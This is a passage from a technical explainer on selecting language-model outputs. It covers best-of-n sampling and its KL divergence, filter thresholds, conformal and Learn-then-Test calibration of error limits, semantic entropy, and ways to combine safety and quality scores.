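For n = 4 this is 0.64 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) presented this formula with the intuition that best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. That would give log n, which is roughly right.

### When the formula is only an upper limit

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had quoted for years as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two outputs, one good and one bad, each with a probability of one half. Best-of-n shows the bad one only if all n candidates are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of the good output rises from one half towards one. It can at most double, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for ten candidates and 3.62 for a hundred,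 and keeps growing with n.

The same arithmetic applies to any verifier that passes half of a generator's outputs, however many different outputs there are, if the system breaks ties at random. With a pass/fail score, best-of-n behaves more like a filter as the number of candidates grows. Its KL divergence levels off at −log w because the score doesn't distinguish between passing outputs.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. For a language model, it is close to exact if the system is unlikely to draw the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error for ten candidates is at most 0.0002 nats. They found the formula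 clearly too high at around 20 candidates when the model writes nearly the same reply each time, as it does when asked for the capital of France. Studies that relied on the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n had moved the distribution, which made the method look worse than it is.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, the chance that the selected output scores higher than one unselected draw, with a tie counting as half a win. For best-of-n it is at most

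n / (n + 1)

Suppose a system draws n + 1 candidates, sets one aside, and selects the highest-scoring of the other n. Without ties, each candidate is equally likely to have the highest score, so the one set aside beats the selected output one time in n + 1, and best-of-n wins the rest. Ties can only lower the win rate of best-of-n. In the two-output example, counting a tie as half a win, that rate never exceeds 75%, because even a selected output that is always good ties with half of the unselected draws.

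This win rate is measured by the score itself. Best-of-4 wins 80% of the time even if the score is a random number attached to each text, so a high win rate is evidence of quality only if a different judge measures it.

### Filter or best-of-n?

A filter's win rate against an unselected draw is 1 − w/2, where w is the fraction of candidates that pass. If a quarter of candidates pass, the unselected draw fails three times in four and loses. The rest of the time both outputs pass and each is equally likely to win, so the filter's win rate is 87.5%. The table compares this filter with best-of-n for continuous scores. The last column gives the highest win rate any method could reach with the same KL divergence.

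| Method | Average draws | KL (nats) | Win rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, top quarter | 4 | 1.39 | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Best-of-7 | 7 | 1.09 | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 91.0% |

With an average of four draws, the filter has a higher win rate than best-of-4. The filter draws until it finds a candidate in the top quarter, then stops. Best-of-4 draws three more candidates even when the first is excellent, and 32% of the time none of its four is in the top quarter. To match the filter's win rate, best-of-n needs 2/w − 1 draws, where w is the fraction of candidates the filter accepts. That is seven draws here, and nearly twice the filter's average when w is small.

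Best-of-n gets more wins per unit of KL divergence than the filter does. The filter makes an output that barely passes four times as likely, just like the best output, and removes one that just misses. Those two borderline outputs are almost equally good, so treating them this differently changes the distribution a lot for little gain. Best-of-n changes the probabilities gradually with rank, and its win rate is within half a percentage point of the highest possible in every row.

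Mroueh proves that if a generator's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, selection can't raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations, where KL is the divergence of the selected outputs' distribution from the generator's, in nats. Best-of-10 and the top-quarter filter both have a KL of about 1.4 nats, so the limit for each is about 1.67 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 raises the average by 1.54 standard deviations and the top-quarter filter raises it by 1.27.

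Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study the win rate based on true quality when candidates are selected with an imperfect score. They find that if the score usually orders two random candidates correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal among methods that only draw and score candidates. This result doesn't extend to the average true reward, for which earlier work had found best-of-n suboptimal.

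### The filter needs a threshold for each prompt

The filter's advantage per draw depends on setting its threshold at the cutoff for the top quarter of each prompt's scores. Best-of-n does not require knowing this cutoff. The right threshold varies from prompt to prompt because reward-model scores have no common scale. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) reports large differences in the median score across 100 prompts, even with the same generator and reward model.

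A fixed threshold can therefore require many draws. If it passes 49% of candidates on half of the prompts and 1% on the other half, the average pass rate and win rate are still 25% and 87.5%, but the average number of draws rises from four to 51 because the harder prompts take an average of 100 draws each. The average KL divergence nearly doubles, to 2.66 nats.

The remedy is to replace the raw score with its percentile among the generator's outputs for that prompt. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that this percentile is also the output's win rate against a fresh draw. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw candidates, but that is the work the filter was supposed to save. Jacobson and colleagues estimate it from a first batch of candidates, using a statistical model fitted to other prompts.

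Kalayci and colleagues update the threshold as candidates arrive. Their method matched the average reward of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer candidates. That is a smaller reduction than the 43% from drawing four candidates instead of seven, perhaps partly because their method has to learn the threshold.

The filter also takes longer to respond. A system can generate the four candidates of best-of-4 at the same time, but a filter that stops at the first candidate to pass has to draw candidates one after another. With a 25% pass rate, one request in ten takes more than eight draws.

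### How best-of-n compares with training on the same score

Developers also use reward models to train the generator. They adjust its weights to raise the average score r, with a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution, so that training aims to maximize the average of r minus β times the KL divergence. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The ideal result is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

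where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". This is an exponentially tilted distribution. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for a given limit on KL divergence, no other distribution has as high an average score.

Best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but with the logarithm of the percentile, log u, in place of r, because its factor u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) log u). Doubling every reward score changes the reward-tilted distribution unless β doubles too, but it doesn't change best-of-n, which depends only on how the replies rank. If one reply scores far above the rest, the reward tilt favors it heavily, while best-of-n gives it the same factor as if it were only slightly ahead.

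Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous reward scores, the two distributions are identical only if the score increases linearly with log u. Few reward models are likely to meet that condition, but the distributions can still be close. Yang and colleagues show that they converge as outputs become very long if the tokens are independent and the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to tokens that depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and show that the gap per token shrinks to zero.

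These results are reassuring about the shape of best-of-n but have little bearing on ordinary use, because n must grow exponentially with length. Allowing 0.01 nats per token in a 1,000-token reply makes 10 nats, which corresponds to about 22,000 candidates. More candidates also strengthen the tilt slowly. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives an approximation in which, under strong assumptions, 1/β grows roughly in proportion to √(2 log n), so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 makes it only about 1.4 times as large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that allows a gentler tilt by choosing among the candidates at random, with higher scores favored.

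### What selection cannot do

Because selection can only show what the generator has written, it can make a rare kind of output only so much more common. If that kind of output has probability p, any way of choosing one of n candidates shows it with probability at most

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is never more than n × p. A correct proof that the generator finds once in 1,000 attempts will appear at most 1% of the time with ten candidates, even with a perfect proof checker.

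The same limit gives some protection against a bad score. If one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, best-of-10 shows a dangerous reply at most once in 1,000 requests, even if the score ranks dangerous replies highest. For a system that keeps drawing candidates until one passes a filter, the limit is p/w, so a filter that passes 1% of candidates could make dangerous replies 100 times as common if it passed every dangerous one.

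In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how close selection can come to choosing a correct output whenever there is one. The small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. When it made eight attempts per issue, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the issues. Their selector, which had a model criticize the edits and compare them in pairs, reached 76.4%, so better selection could have added at most 2.6 percentage points.

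More attempts would probably have produced a correct edit for some of the other 21% of issues. An issue that the model solves 1% of the time has an 8% chance of a correct edit in eight attempts and a 63% chance in 100. But some issues may be blind spots, which the model has no chance of solving. If so, coverage will level off below 100%. Eight failures aren't enough to tell whether an issue is a blind spot or just difficult.

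Drawing more candidates also doesn't show which of them are good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a task that has M possible answers, all but one of them acceptable. The generator picks uniformly among all M answers, whichever one is bad, so a selector with no other evidence can't identify the bad answer even after a million draws.

### Counting selection in bits

Each halving of a filter's pass rate adds one bit of KL divergence. In best-of-n, each doubling of n adds about one bit when n is large and ties are rare. Large divergences therefore require many candidates. OpenAI estimated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 to reach 10 nats, or about 14 bits.

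Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* informally applies similar accounting to an illustration made with the image generator Midjourney, estimating how much information the user contributed. Gwern counts fewer than 20 bits for a prompt of about eight words, 13 for thousands of earlier ratings that taught the system the user's taste, 9 for a style reference, and fewer than 20 for five to ten rounds of choosing among four images, at up to two bits per round. The total is under 65 bits. By this estimate, the rounds of choosing added about as much information as the prompt but took far more effort.

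Recording which of four images somebody picked takes two bits per round, but by the KL formula, best-of-4 moves the distribution by at most 0.92 bits. The record also includes the fact that the other three images were worse, which a reader who sees only the chosen image doesn't learn. This accounts for the 1.08-bit difference, which is the (n − 1)/n term in the formula, converted from nats.

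## Where should the threshold be set?

The right threshold for a filter depends on what a bad output costs compared with what a good one is worth. Suppose a good output is worth B to the user, a bad one costs C, and showing nothing is worth zero. If an output has probability p of being good, showing it is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C on average, which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct answer saves somebody ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty. Then C = 3B and the threshold is 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right saves two minutes on average, and one with a 70% chance wastes two. The threshold would be 0.5 if a wrong answer wasted ten minutes, and 0.9 if it wasted ninety.

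Showing nothing may also have a value, V, which changes the threshold to (C + V)/(B + C). If a colleague could answer instead and the user would still save five minutes, the threshold rises to 0.875. If showing nothing wastes five minutes of the user's time, V is negative and the threshold falls to 0.625.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting the same rule into test questions. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is three points at t = 0.75. The model then has to apply the threshold itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this for any confidence target given in the prompt, and notes that an earlier method produced the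 same behavior at different targets. A threshold applied outside the model is easier to check, because a developer can measure its effect on labeled data. The developer can also change it without retraining the model.

### Calibrated scores

The cost rule requires a probability, but a reward-model score of 3.2 or a judge's grade of 8 isn't one. Even scores that look like probabilities can be far from the actual chance that an output is correct. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested open-weight models on eight datasets. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% for extracting data into JSON (a structured text format) to 80% for one set of factual questions.

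Scores are calibrated if they match how often outputs are good, so that 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are good. To calibrate a raw score, a developer labels a sample of outputs as good or bad, groups them by score, and calculates the share of good ones in each group. If 70% of the outputs that a judge model grades 9 out of 10 are good, a grade of 9 becomes a calibrated score of 0.70, which is below a threshold of 0.75.

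In a hypothetical example, 300 of 1,000 outputs have a calibrated score of 0.95, another 300 have 0.85, 200 have 0.70 and the last 200 have 0.40. The table shows the results at each threshold if a good output is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −3.

| Lowest score shown | Yield | Precision | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 95% | 240 |
| 0.85 | 60% | 90% | 360 |
| 0.70 | 80% | 85% | 320 |
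| 0.40 | 100% | 76% | 40 |

Lowering the threshold raises yield and reduces precision. The total value is highest when the system shows only the outputs that score 0.85 or more, as the cost rule predicts. Adding the 200 outputs that score 0.70 still gives a precision of 85%, well above 75%, but lowers the total value by 40 points. The cost rule therefore applies to each output, not to the average of everything shown.

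A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which outputs to show. If all of these outputs had a score of 0.76, the score would be calibrated, since 76% of them are good. But with a threshold of 0.75, the system would then show all of them, for a total value of 40 instead of 360.

### Limits on the error rate

Developers often can't quantify how bad a mistake is, so they limit the error rate instead, for example by requiring that at most 10% of shown answers be wrong. Researchers use the term "selective predictor" for a system that answers only when it is confident enough.

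The error rate among shown outputs differs from the error rate over all requests. If a system gets 1,000 requests and shows 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, its error rate is 5% over all requests but 50% among shown answers. The second rate is the one that matters to readers. A system can meet any limit on the first rate by showing fewer answers, even if the answers it does show are often wrong.

Some limits require a system to withhold a lot. If a fraction μ of all outputs is wrong and the limit is α, Kotte shows that the system must withhold at least

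(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs. This is the share it would withhold if it could pick out only wrong ones. In the table's example, 24% of outputs are wrong, so a 10% limit means withholding at least 15.6%. The score in the example isn't perfect, and the system has to withhold 40%. On the factual questions with an 80% error rate, even a perfect score would have to withhold 78%. A developer can make this calculation before fitting any threshold.

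### Split conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a score into a guarantee without assuming that the score is any good. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. Collect n requests with known correct answers that the model did not see in training.
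2. For each request, compute how badly the correct answer scores, for example one minus the probability that the model assigns to it.
3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new request, keep every possible answer whose number is at most q.

With 99 requests and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest number. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90 and staying in the set. This holds even if the score is random noise, but the set would then have to contain most of the possible answers.

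The guarantee is an average over all requests, and it covers how often the filter keeps a correct answer, not how often it removes wrong ones. A set of ten answers counts as a success if it includes the correct one. A developer can also calibrate on the opposite group. Angelopoulos and Bates used harmless online comments to set a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless comments, and it caught 70% of toxic ones. But the share of unflagged comments that are toxic also depends on how many toxic comments people post, so this method doesn't limit the error rate among shown outputs either.

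### Learn then test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that does limit it. The developer treats each possible threshold as a claim to test:

1. Choose the limit α, an acceptable chance of failure δ, and a list of thresholds from strictest to most lenient, all before looking at the calibration labels.
2. At each threshold, count the calibration outputs that pass, m, and the wrong ones among them, k.
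3. Compute the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in m outputs if the true error rate were exactly α. This is the p-value, and a small one is evidence that the true rate is below α.
4. Starting with the strictest threshold, certify each one whose p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first that fails.
5. Use the most lenient certified threshold. If there is none, the limit is out of reach with this data.

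Suppose the limit and δ are both 5%, and 400 calibration outputs meet the threshold. If 12 of them are errors, the p-value is 3.6% and the threshold passes the test, but one more error would raise the p-value to 6.1% and the threshold would fail. With 400 outputs, the observed error rate can therefore be at most 3% to certify a limit of 5%.

Stopping at the first failure matters because if a developer tested 100 unsuitable thresholds at 5% each and kept any that passed, some would probably pass by luck. With a fixed order and this stopping rule, the procedure can certify an unsuitable threshold only if the first unsuitable one it reaches passes by luck, which has a probability of at most 5%. The alternative, testing every threshold at δ divided by the number of thresholds, is stricter.

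A very strict first threshold may let through too few outputs to certify anything, and the procedure would stop immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this in their image-classification test by leaving out thresholds that fewer than 25 calibration items passed.

The developer can then say with 95% confidence that, at the threshold they will use, at most 5% of the outputs the system shows are wrong. This limit applies to the average over different kinds of request, so the error rate could be 2% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones.

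### How much labeled data this takes

If the true error rate among outputs that pass the threshold were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in m of them would be 0.99^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 299. Certifying an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 passed outputs if none are wrong, 473 if one is wrong, and 628 if two are. Certifying a rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000 with no errors.

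Only outputs that pass the filter count toward the required sample, so if 30% pass, a developer has to run about 1,000 requests to get 300. Testing 20 thresholds, with δ divided equally among them, raises the requirement to about 600 passed outputs with no errors.

Even a good filter will often fail the minimum test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 outputs without an error. A developer who expects to certify a 1% limit therefore needs a much better filter or a much larger sample.

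The number of outputs needed also depends on the statistical formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple, widely used bound, requires about 15,000 passed outputs with no errors to certify the same 1% limit. It requires more than the exact calculation because it allows for the largest possible variation in the errors, while the exact calculation accounts for the fact that rare errors vary little.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares the two formulas on question answering, repeating each test with 100 random splits of the data. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 21% of questions incorrectly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. With a 5% limit on the error rate, the exact formula gave a threshold in every split, and the system answered 57% of questions with an average error rate of 4.3%. Hoeffding's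 inequality gave no threshold in 89 of the 100 splits. With a 10% limit, the exact formula let the system answer 77% of questions.

Weaker models often could not meet the strict limits. For Vicuna-13B, which got 35% of the questions wrong, the exact formula found a threshold for the 5% limit in only 14 splits, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%. The average can exceed the limit because the guarantee limits the chance that the procedure certifies a bad threshold, but does not ensure that 95% of the certified thresholds are good. When few splits yield a threshold, a disproportionate share of those that do have samples in which the model happened to make unusually few errors.

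Another problem is that Dong and Shinnou's proof doesn't cover their published algorithm. The proof assumes a fixed list of thresholds and divides δ among them. The algorithm tries every score in the calibration data as a threshold, testing each at the full δ, and keeps the most lenient one that passes, even if stricter ones failed.

### Why a safety margin is necessary

A simpler method is to choose the most lenient threshold at which the error rate on the calibration data stays within the limit. This tends to pick thresholds that look better than they are. As the threshold falls, each correct output let in lowers the error rate among shown outputs and each wrong one raises it, so the method can pick a point where the rate happens to be low.

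*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a published version of this method exceeds its error limit, even though it includes a small correction for sample size. With 25 calibration items and a 20% limit, the error rate among shown outputs is 20.8%, averaged over all possible calibration samples.

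Their remedy starts from a strict threshold, certified on separate data to keep the error rate below the limit by some margin. It then lowers the threshold past further calibration items, few enough that the margin would cover the errors if all of them were wrong. On CommonsenseQA with the larger Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% error limit, this raised yield from 67.3% to 77.5%, with an error rate of 7.8%. The uncorrected method showed nearly every answer and also stayed within the limit, with an error rate of 16.0%.

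The correction therefore withholds many answers to prevent a violation of less than one percentage point in a constructed case. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 0.4% of questions on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Learn-then-test methods had higher yields in 51 of 60 comparisons. Their guarantee also applies to the particular threshold in use, while Wang and colleagues' guarantee is an average over many possible calibrations. A developer who calibrates once and deploys the result will usually want a guarantee for that specific threshold.

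About 23% of the answers that the correction added on CommonsenseQA were wrong. The system stayed within its 20% error limit because the answers it already showed were wrong much less often. If a developer chose 20% because a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the added answers do more harm than good on average. An error limit applies to all the shown answers together, so strong ones can make up for weak ones, whereas a rule that weighs harm against benefit judges each answer separately.

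Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, take a less cautious approach. They choose the most lenient threshold that meets the error limit on the calibration data, provided every stricter threshold also meets it, with a small correction that shrinks as the sample grows. With a 15% limit, the average error rates were 14.3% on one dataset and 13.8% on another, and the system answered 46.2% and 58.7% of questions. These percentages of questions answered were 6.1 and 7.4 points higher than with Hoeffding's inequality. However, the guarantee holds only as the calibration sample size approaches infinity.

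None of these methods can make up for a poor model or score. The most successful of Kotte's three methods certified a threshold in 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with limits of up to 20%. It succeeded in 72 of the 88 combinations where errors varied little from one output to the next, but in only 8 of the other 628.

### Confident wrong answers

Many of these systems score an answer by its semantic entropy. The system draws several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

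H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g), summed over the groups g

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. If all ten answers agree, H is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69. A filter on entropy shows an answer when H is low, so it has the same weakness as voting: ten identical wrong answers get a perfect score.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that when Qwen3-4B answered TriviaQA questions, a large share of its answers had an entropy near zero, and these included both correct and wrong ones. No threshold can separate answers with the same score, so even the strictest filter shows this whole group, and the error rate of the answers shown can't fall below the group's error rate.

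Their solution adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer will be correct. The developer has to train it on labeled answers. Whether the probe or entropy worked better depended on the model. For Qwen3-4B, the probe gave a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random correct one 89% of the time, compared with 84% for entropy. For Ministral 8B, the probe did so 75% of the time, compared with 82% for entropy. Combining the two scores generally improved the trade-off between error and yield and helped the system meet its error limits more accurately. The main exception was one form of entropy on the hardest medical questions.

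On biomedical questions with Ministral 8B, filters based only on entropy far exceeded strict error limits. Some of the excess may come from the method, because Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds by the observed error rate, with no safety margin, and recorded the model's unfiltered error rate when a threshold let nothing through. Dong and Shinnou also used semantic entropy but added a safety margin, and their error rates mostly stayed within the limits. With a safety margin, confident wrong answers are more likely to reduce the share of answers that pass the filter, or make a strict limit unattainable, than to push the error rate over the limit unnoticed.

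### Thresholds inside a pipeline

A threshold that works for one candidate per request can fail when the system keeps drawing candidates until one passes. Suppose a verifier passes 2% of bad candidates. For a request on which the generator never produces a good candidate, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes in k tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^k

The chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong output is 2% for one try, 10% for five, and 33% for 20. These figures assume the verifier's mistakes are independent. If it misses the same flaw every time, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer requests and the chance rises more slowly.

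Suppose that on 90% of requests half of the candidates are good, and on the other 10% none are. The verifier passes every good candidate and 2% of bad ones. With a single draw, the system shows an output for 46% of requests, and 2.4% of these outputs are wrong. With up to 20 draws, it shows an output for 93% of requests, and 5.5% are wrong. The error rate rises because requests with no good candidates get more chances to produce a false positive, so they make up a larger share of what users see. For any one request, the chance that a passing output is wrong stays the same.

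To keep the chance of a false positive at 2% over 20 tries, a verifier could pass no more than 0.1% of bad candidates. Confirming that rate would require testing the verifier on about 3,000 bad candidates and seeing none pass. The chance of a false positive also grows when a user presses "regenerate" until something appears, even if the system draws only one candidate each time.

The threshold should be calibrated on the whole pipeline. Each calibration item should be one request that goes through every draw, filter and ranking step, and its label should describe the output the user would see. Changing the number of draws requires a new calibration.

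A confidence threshold can also become less reliable when a judge has more candidates to rank. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges to pick the candidate that people preferred, or abstain when the judge's confidence was below a threshold. They fitted the threshold so that the judge's choices should reach a target level of agreement with people in at least 90% of random data splits. With Qwen2.5-72B judging text summaries, the choices reached the target in 82% of splits with five candidates and only 50% with 20. With more candidates, the judge spreads its probability over more options, and higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement.

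Li and colleagues therefore split the decision in two. Conformal calibration first produces a shortlist that contains the preferred candidate at least 90% of the time. The system then picks the judge's top-ranked candidate only if its lead over the rest of the shortlist exceeds a threshold. This threshold is set to target 90% agreement when the preferred candidate is on the list, so the combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The method met its target in at least 91% of splits for every number of candidates. With ten candidates, it made a choice in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for a single threshold on the same kind of margin.

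The combined guarantee assumes that raising the required margin does not make the preferred candidate more likely to be missing from the shortlist. Li and colleagues tested this assumption but did not prove it. The guarantee covers only agreement about which candidate is best, so a system that must avoid showing bad outputs needs a separate threshold on quality.

### What breaks the guarantees

All of these guarantees assume that new requests resemble the calibration requests. Suppose a filter's error rate is 1% on English requests and 10% on others. If 5% of the calibration requests are not in English and the filter passes the same share of both groups, the overall error rate is 1.45%. If the product becomes popular abroad and non-English requests rise to 40% of the total, the error rate becomes 4.6%, even though the system has not changed.

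If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the calibration data can help. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of medical scans, where the calibration set has equal numbers of infants and adults but only 5% of patients in practice are infants. Each infant's scan then gets a weight of 0.1 and each adult's gets 1.9. If the data change slowly in an unknown way, they suggest giving recent data more weight. Both methods reduce the effective sample size, which makes strict limits harder to certify.

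Reweighting does not help when the model changes. A new generator, judge or prompt can change what a score of 0.8 means. Even a better generator may do this if its remaining mistakes are more convincing. A company that uses another firm's model can lose its guarantee without knowing if the provider updates the model.

Relying on user feedback creates a different problem, because users can report errors only in outputs they see. The developer can't tell when withheld outputs have become reliable, so the system keeps withholding them. The developer also learns that shown outputs have become unreliable only after users have seen the errors. Kotte proves that when conditions can change arbitrarily, a method that gets feedback only on shown outputs can't guarantee an error limit unless it shows nothing.

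Kotte also tested thresholds fitted on one dataset and used on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting the threshold after each observed error did no better. These were hard cases, since the models got at least 40% wrong on every new dataset. When the change was milder, the same adjustment reduced violations from 15 of 25 tests to one.

A monitor that received labels for withheld outputs as well as shown ones had no violations in the 16 transfers, because it withheld outputs whenever it lacked evidence that they met the limit. On tasks where the limit was realistic, it showed 65–97% of outputs. In a product, people could provide some of this evidence by labeling a random sample of withheld outputs. Counting how often users accept suggestions can't replace these labels, because users accept some bad suggestions.

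### When nothing passes

Fallbacks can be compared in the same units used to set the original threshold. In the earlier example, a correct answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes thirty. If the best candidate has a 60% chance of being right, showing it wastes a net six minutes on average, while showing nothing wastes none. Showing nothing suits a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot, since the programmer may not have asked for a suggestion.

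Showing the candidate with a warning helps only if the user checks the candidate. If checking takes four minutes and catches every error, the average saving is two minutes. If users ignore the warning, the result is the same as having no threshold. Passing the request to the colleague saves the user five minutes, which is better than either outcome as long as the colleague's time is not too valuable.

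Generating another output takes only more computation and time, but each new output is another chance for a false positive. Passing the request to a stronger model can work better if each model has its own calibrated threshold. Li and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter judge and passed low-confidence cases to a 32-billion-parameter judge, then to a 72-billion-parameter one. This chain made a choice in 78% of cases, compared with 64% for the largest model alone, and the largest model made only about a quarter of the chain's choices.

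For longer texts, a system can also make the answer less specific. Someone may be unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897 but confident that she was born in 1897. The vaguer claim is true whenever the specific one is, so it is at least as likely to be correct. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a system that splits a text into separate claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. If the confidence in a claim is below the threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes. If none passes, the system deletes the claim.

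Across five models and two sets of factual writing tasks, making uncertain claims vaguer gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting them, by up to 36% on a measure that covers all thresholds. The method requires several extra model calls, and its main version relies on the model's stated confidence, so false claims that the model is confident about stay in the text. It also doesn't suit tasks that need exact details, since a vaguer dosage or line of code usually isn't useful, though a vaguer biography still is.

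## How are safety and quality combined in one selection rule?

If a system scores safety and quality separately, the developer has to decide how to combine the scores. The system can remove the unsafe candidates and rank the rest by quality. It can take a weighted sum of the two scores and show the candidate with the highest total. Or it can rank all the candidates by quality and then check only the winner for safety.

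The results differ for the five replies about bathroom mould. Filtering at a safety score of 0.80 and then ranking by quality selected reply D, which suggests diluted bleach with gloves and an open window. The last three columns of the table give a weighted sum, w × quality/10 + safety, for three values of w.

| Reply | Quality | Safety | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 3.15 | 4.97 |
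| B | 8.4 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 3.23 | 4.91 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 2.49 |
| D | 7.8 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 3.20 | 4.76 |
| E | 6.9 | 0.97 | 1.66 | 3.04 | 4.42 |

The sum selects E at w = 1, B at w = 3, and A, which would produce chlorine gas if followed, at w = 5. At w = 2 it selects D, as the filter does, but that weight is only right for these five replies. A sixth reply with a quality of 9.9 and a safety score of 0.50 would score 2.48 and beat D's 2.42. The filter would remove that reply regardless of its quality.

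The filter has the opposite fault near its threshold, where a tiny difference in safety score can outweigh a large difference in quality. If the threshold is 0.80, the filter rejects a reply with a quality of 9.9 and a safety score of 0.79, but shows one with a quality of 3.0 and a safety score of 0.80. Few safety scores are accurate to a hundredth, so this choice is close to arbitrary. A weighted sum handles this case better.

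A developer can make a weighted sum behave like a filter by subtracting a penalty from every candidate below the safety threshold. If the penalty is larger than the range of quality scores, no failing candidate can beat a passing one. The system will still select a candidate when all of them fail, so it also needs a rule for showing nothing.

### Checking only the winner

Ranking by quality and checking only the winner takes one safety check instead of five, but it can reject the winner and leave good candidates unused. In the mould example, A ranks first and fails, so the system shows nothing even though D would have passed. If the system goes down the ranking until a candidate passes, it rejects A and B and shows D after three checks. This always gives the same result as filtering first, because both methods show the highest-quality candidate that passes. Going down the ranking saves computation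 when the safety check takes more computation than the quality score, and filtering first saves it in the opposite case.

Checking only the winner and then stopping does have one advantage when all five candidates are unsafe, because there is only one chance of passing an unsafe candidate by mistake. Filtering first creates five chances for this mistake, and drawing until something passes also creates repeated chances.

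### A grammar filter in front of a ranker

In *Generate, Filter, and Rank*, Challa, Upasani and colleagues at Facebook (2019) argued that assistants that turn data such as a weather forecast into a sentence should filter candidate sentences before ranking them. They objected that ranking mixes up acceptability, which is largely objective, with naturalness, which is subjective. A ranker that scores both together can prefer a fluent sentence that leaves out the chance of snow.

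Challa and colleagues had four generators write up to three responses each for a set of weather scenarios, and paid crowdworkers to judge the grammar of about 33,000 responses. They then trained a small neural network to predict those judgments and set its threshold for a precision of 98%. Its recall was 72.8%, so it rejected more than a quarter of the grammatical responses. They accepted this loss so that users would very rarely see an ungrammatical response.

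When a simple language model ranked all the responses, its first choice was ungrammatical in 29.4% of cases. Applying the filter before ranking reduced this to 2.4%. Semantic errors, such as a wrong or missing fact, also fell from 8.2% to 0.75%, although the filter was trained only on grammar. The comparison seems to cover the whole dataset, including the filter's training data, so results on new scenarios might be worse.

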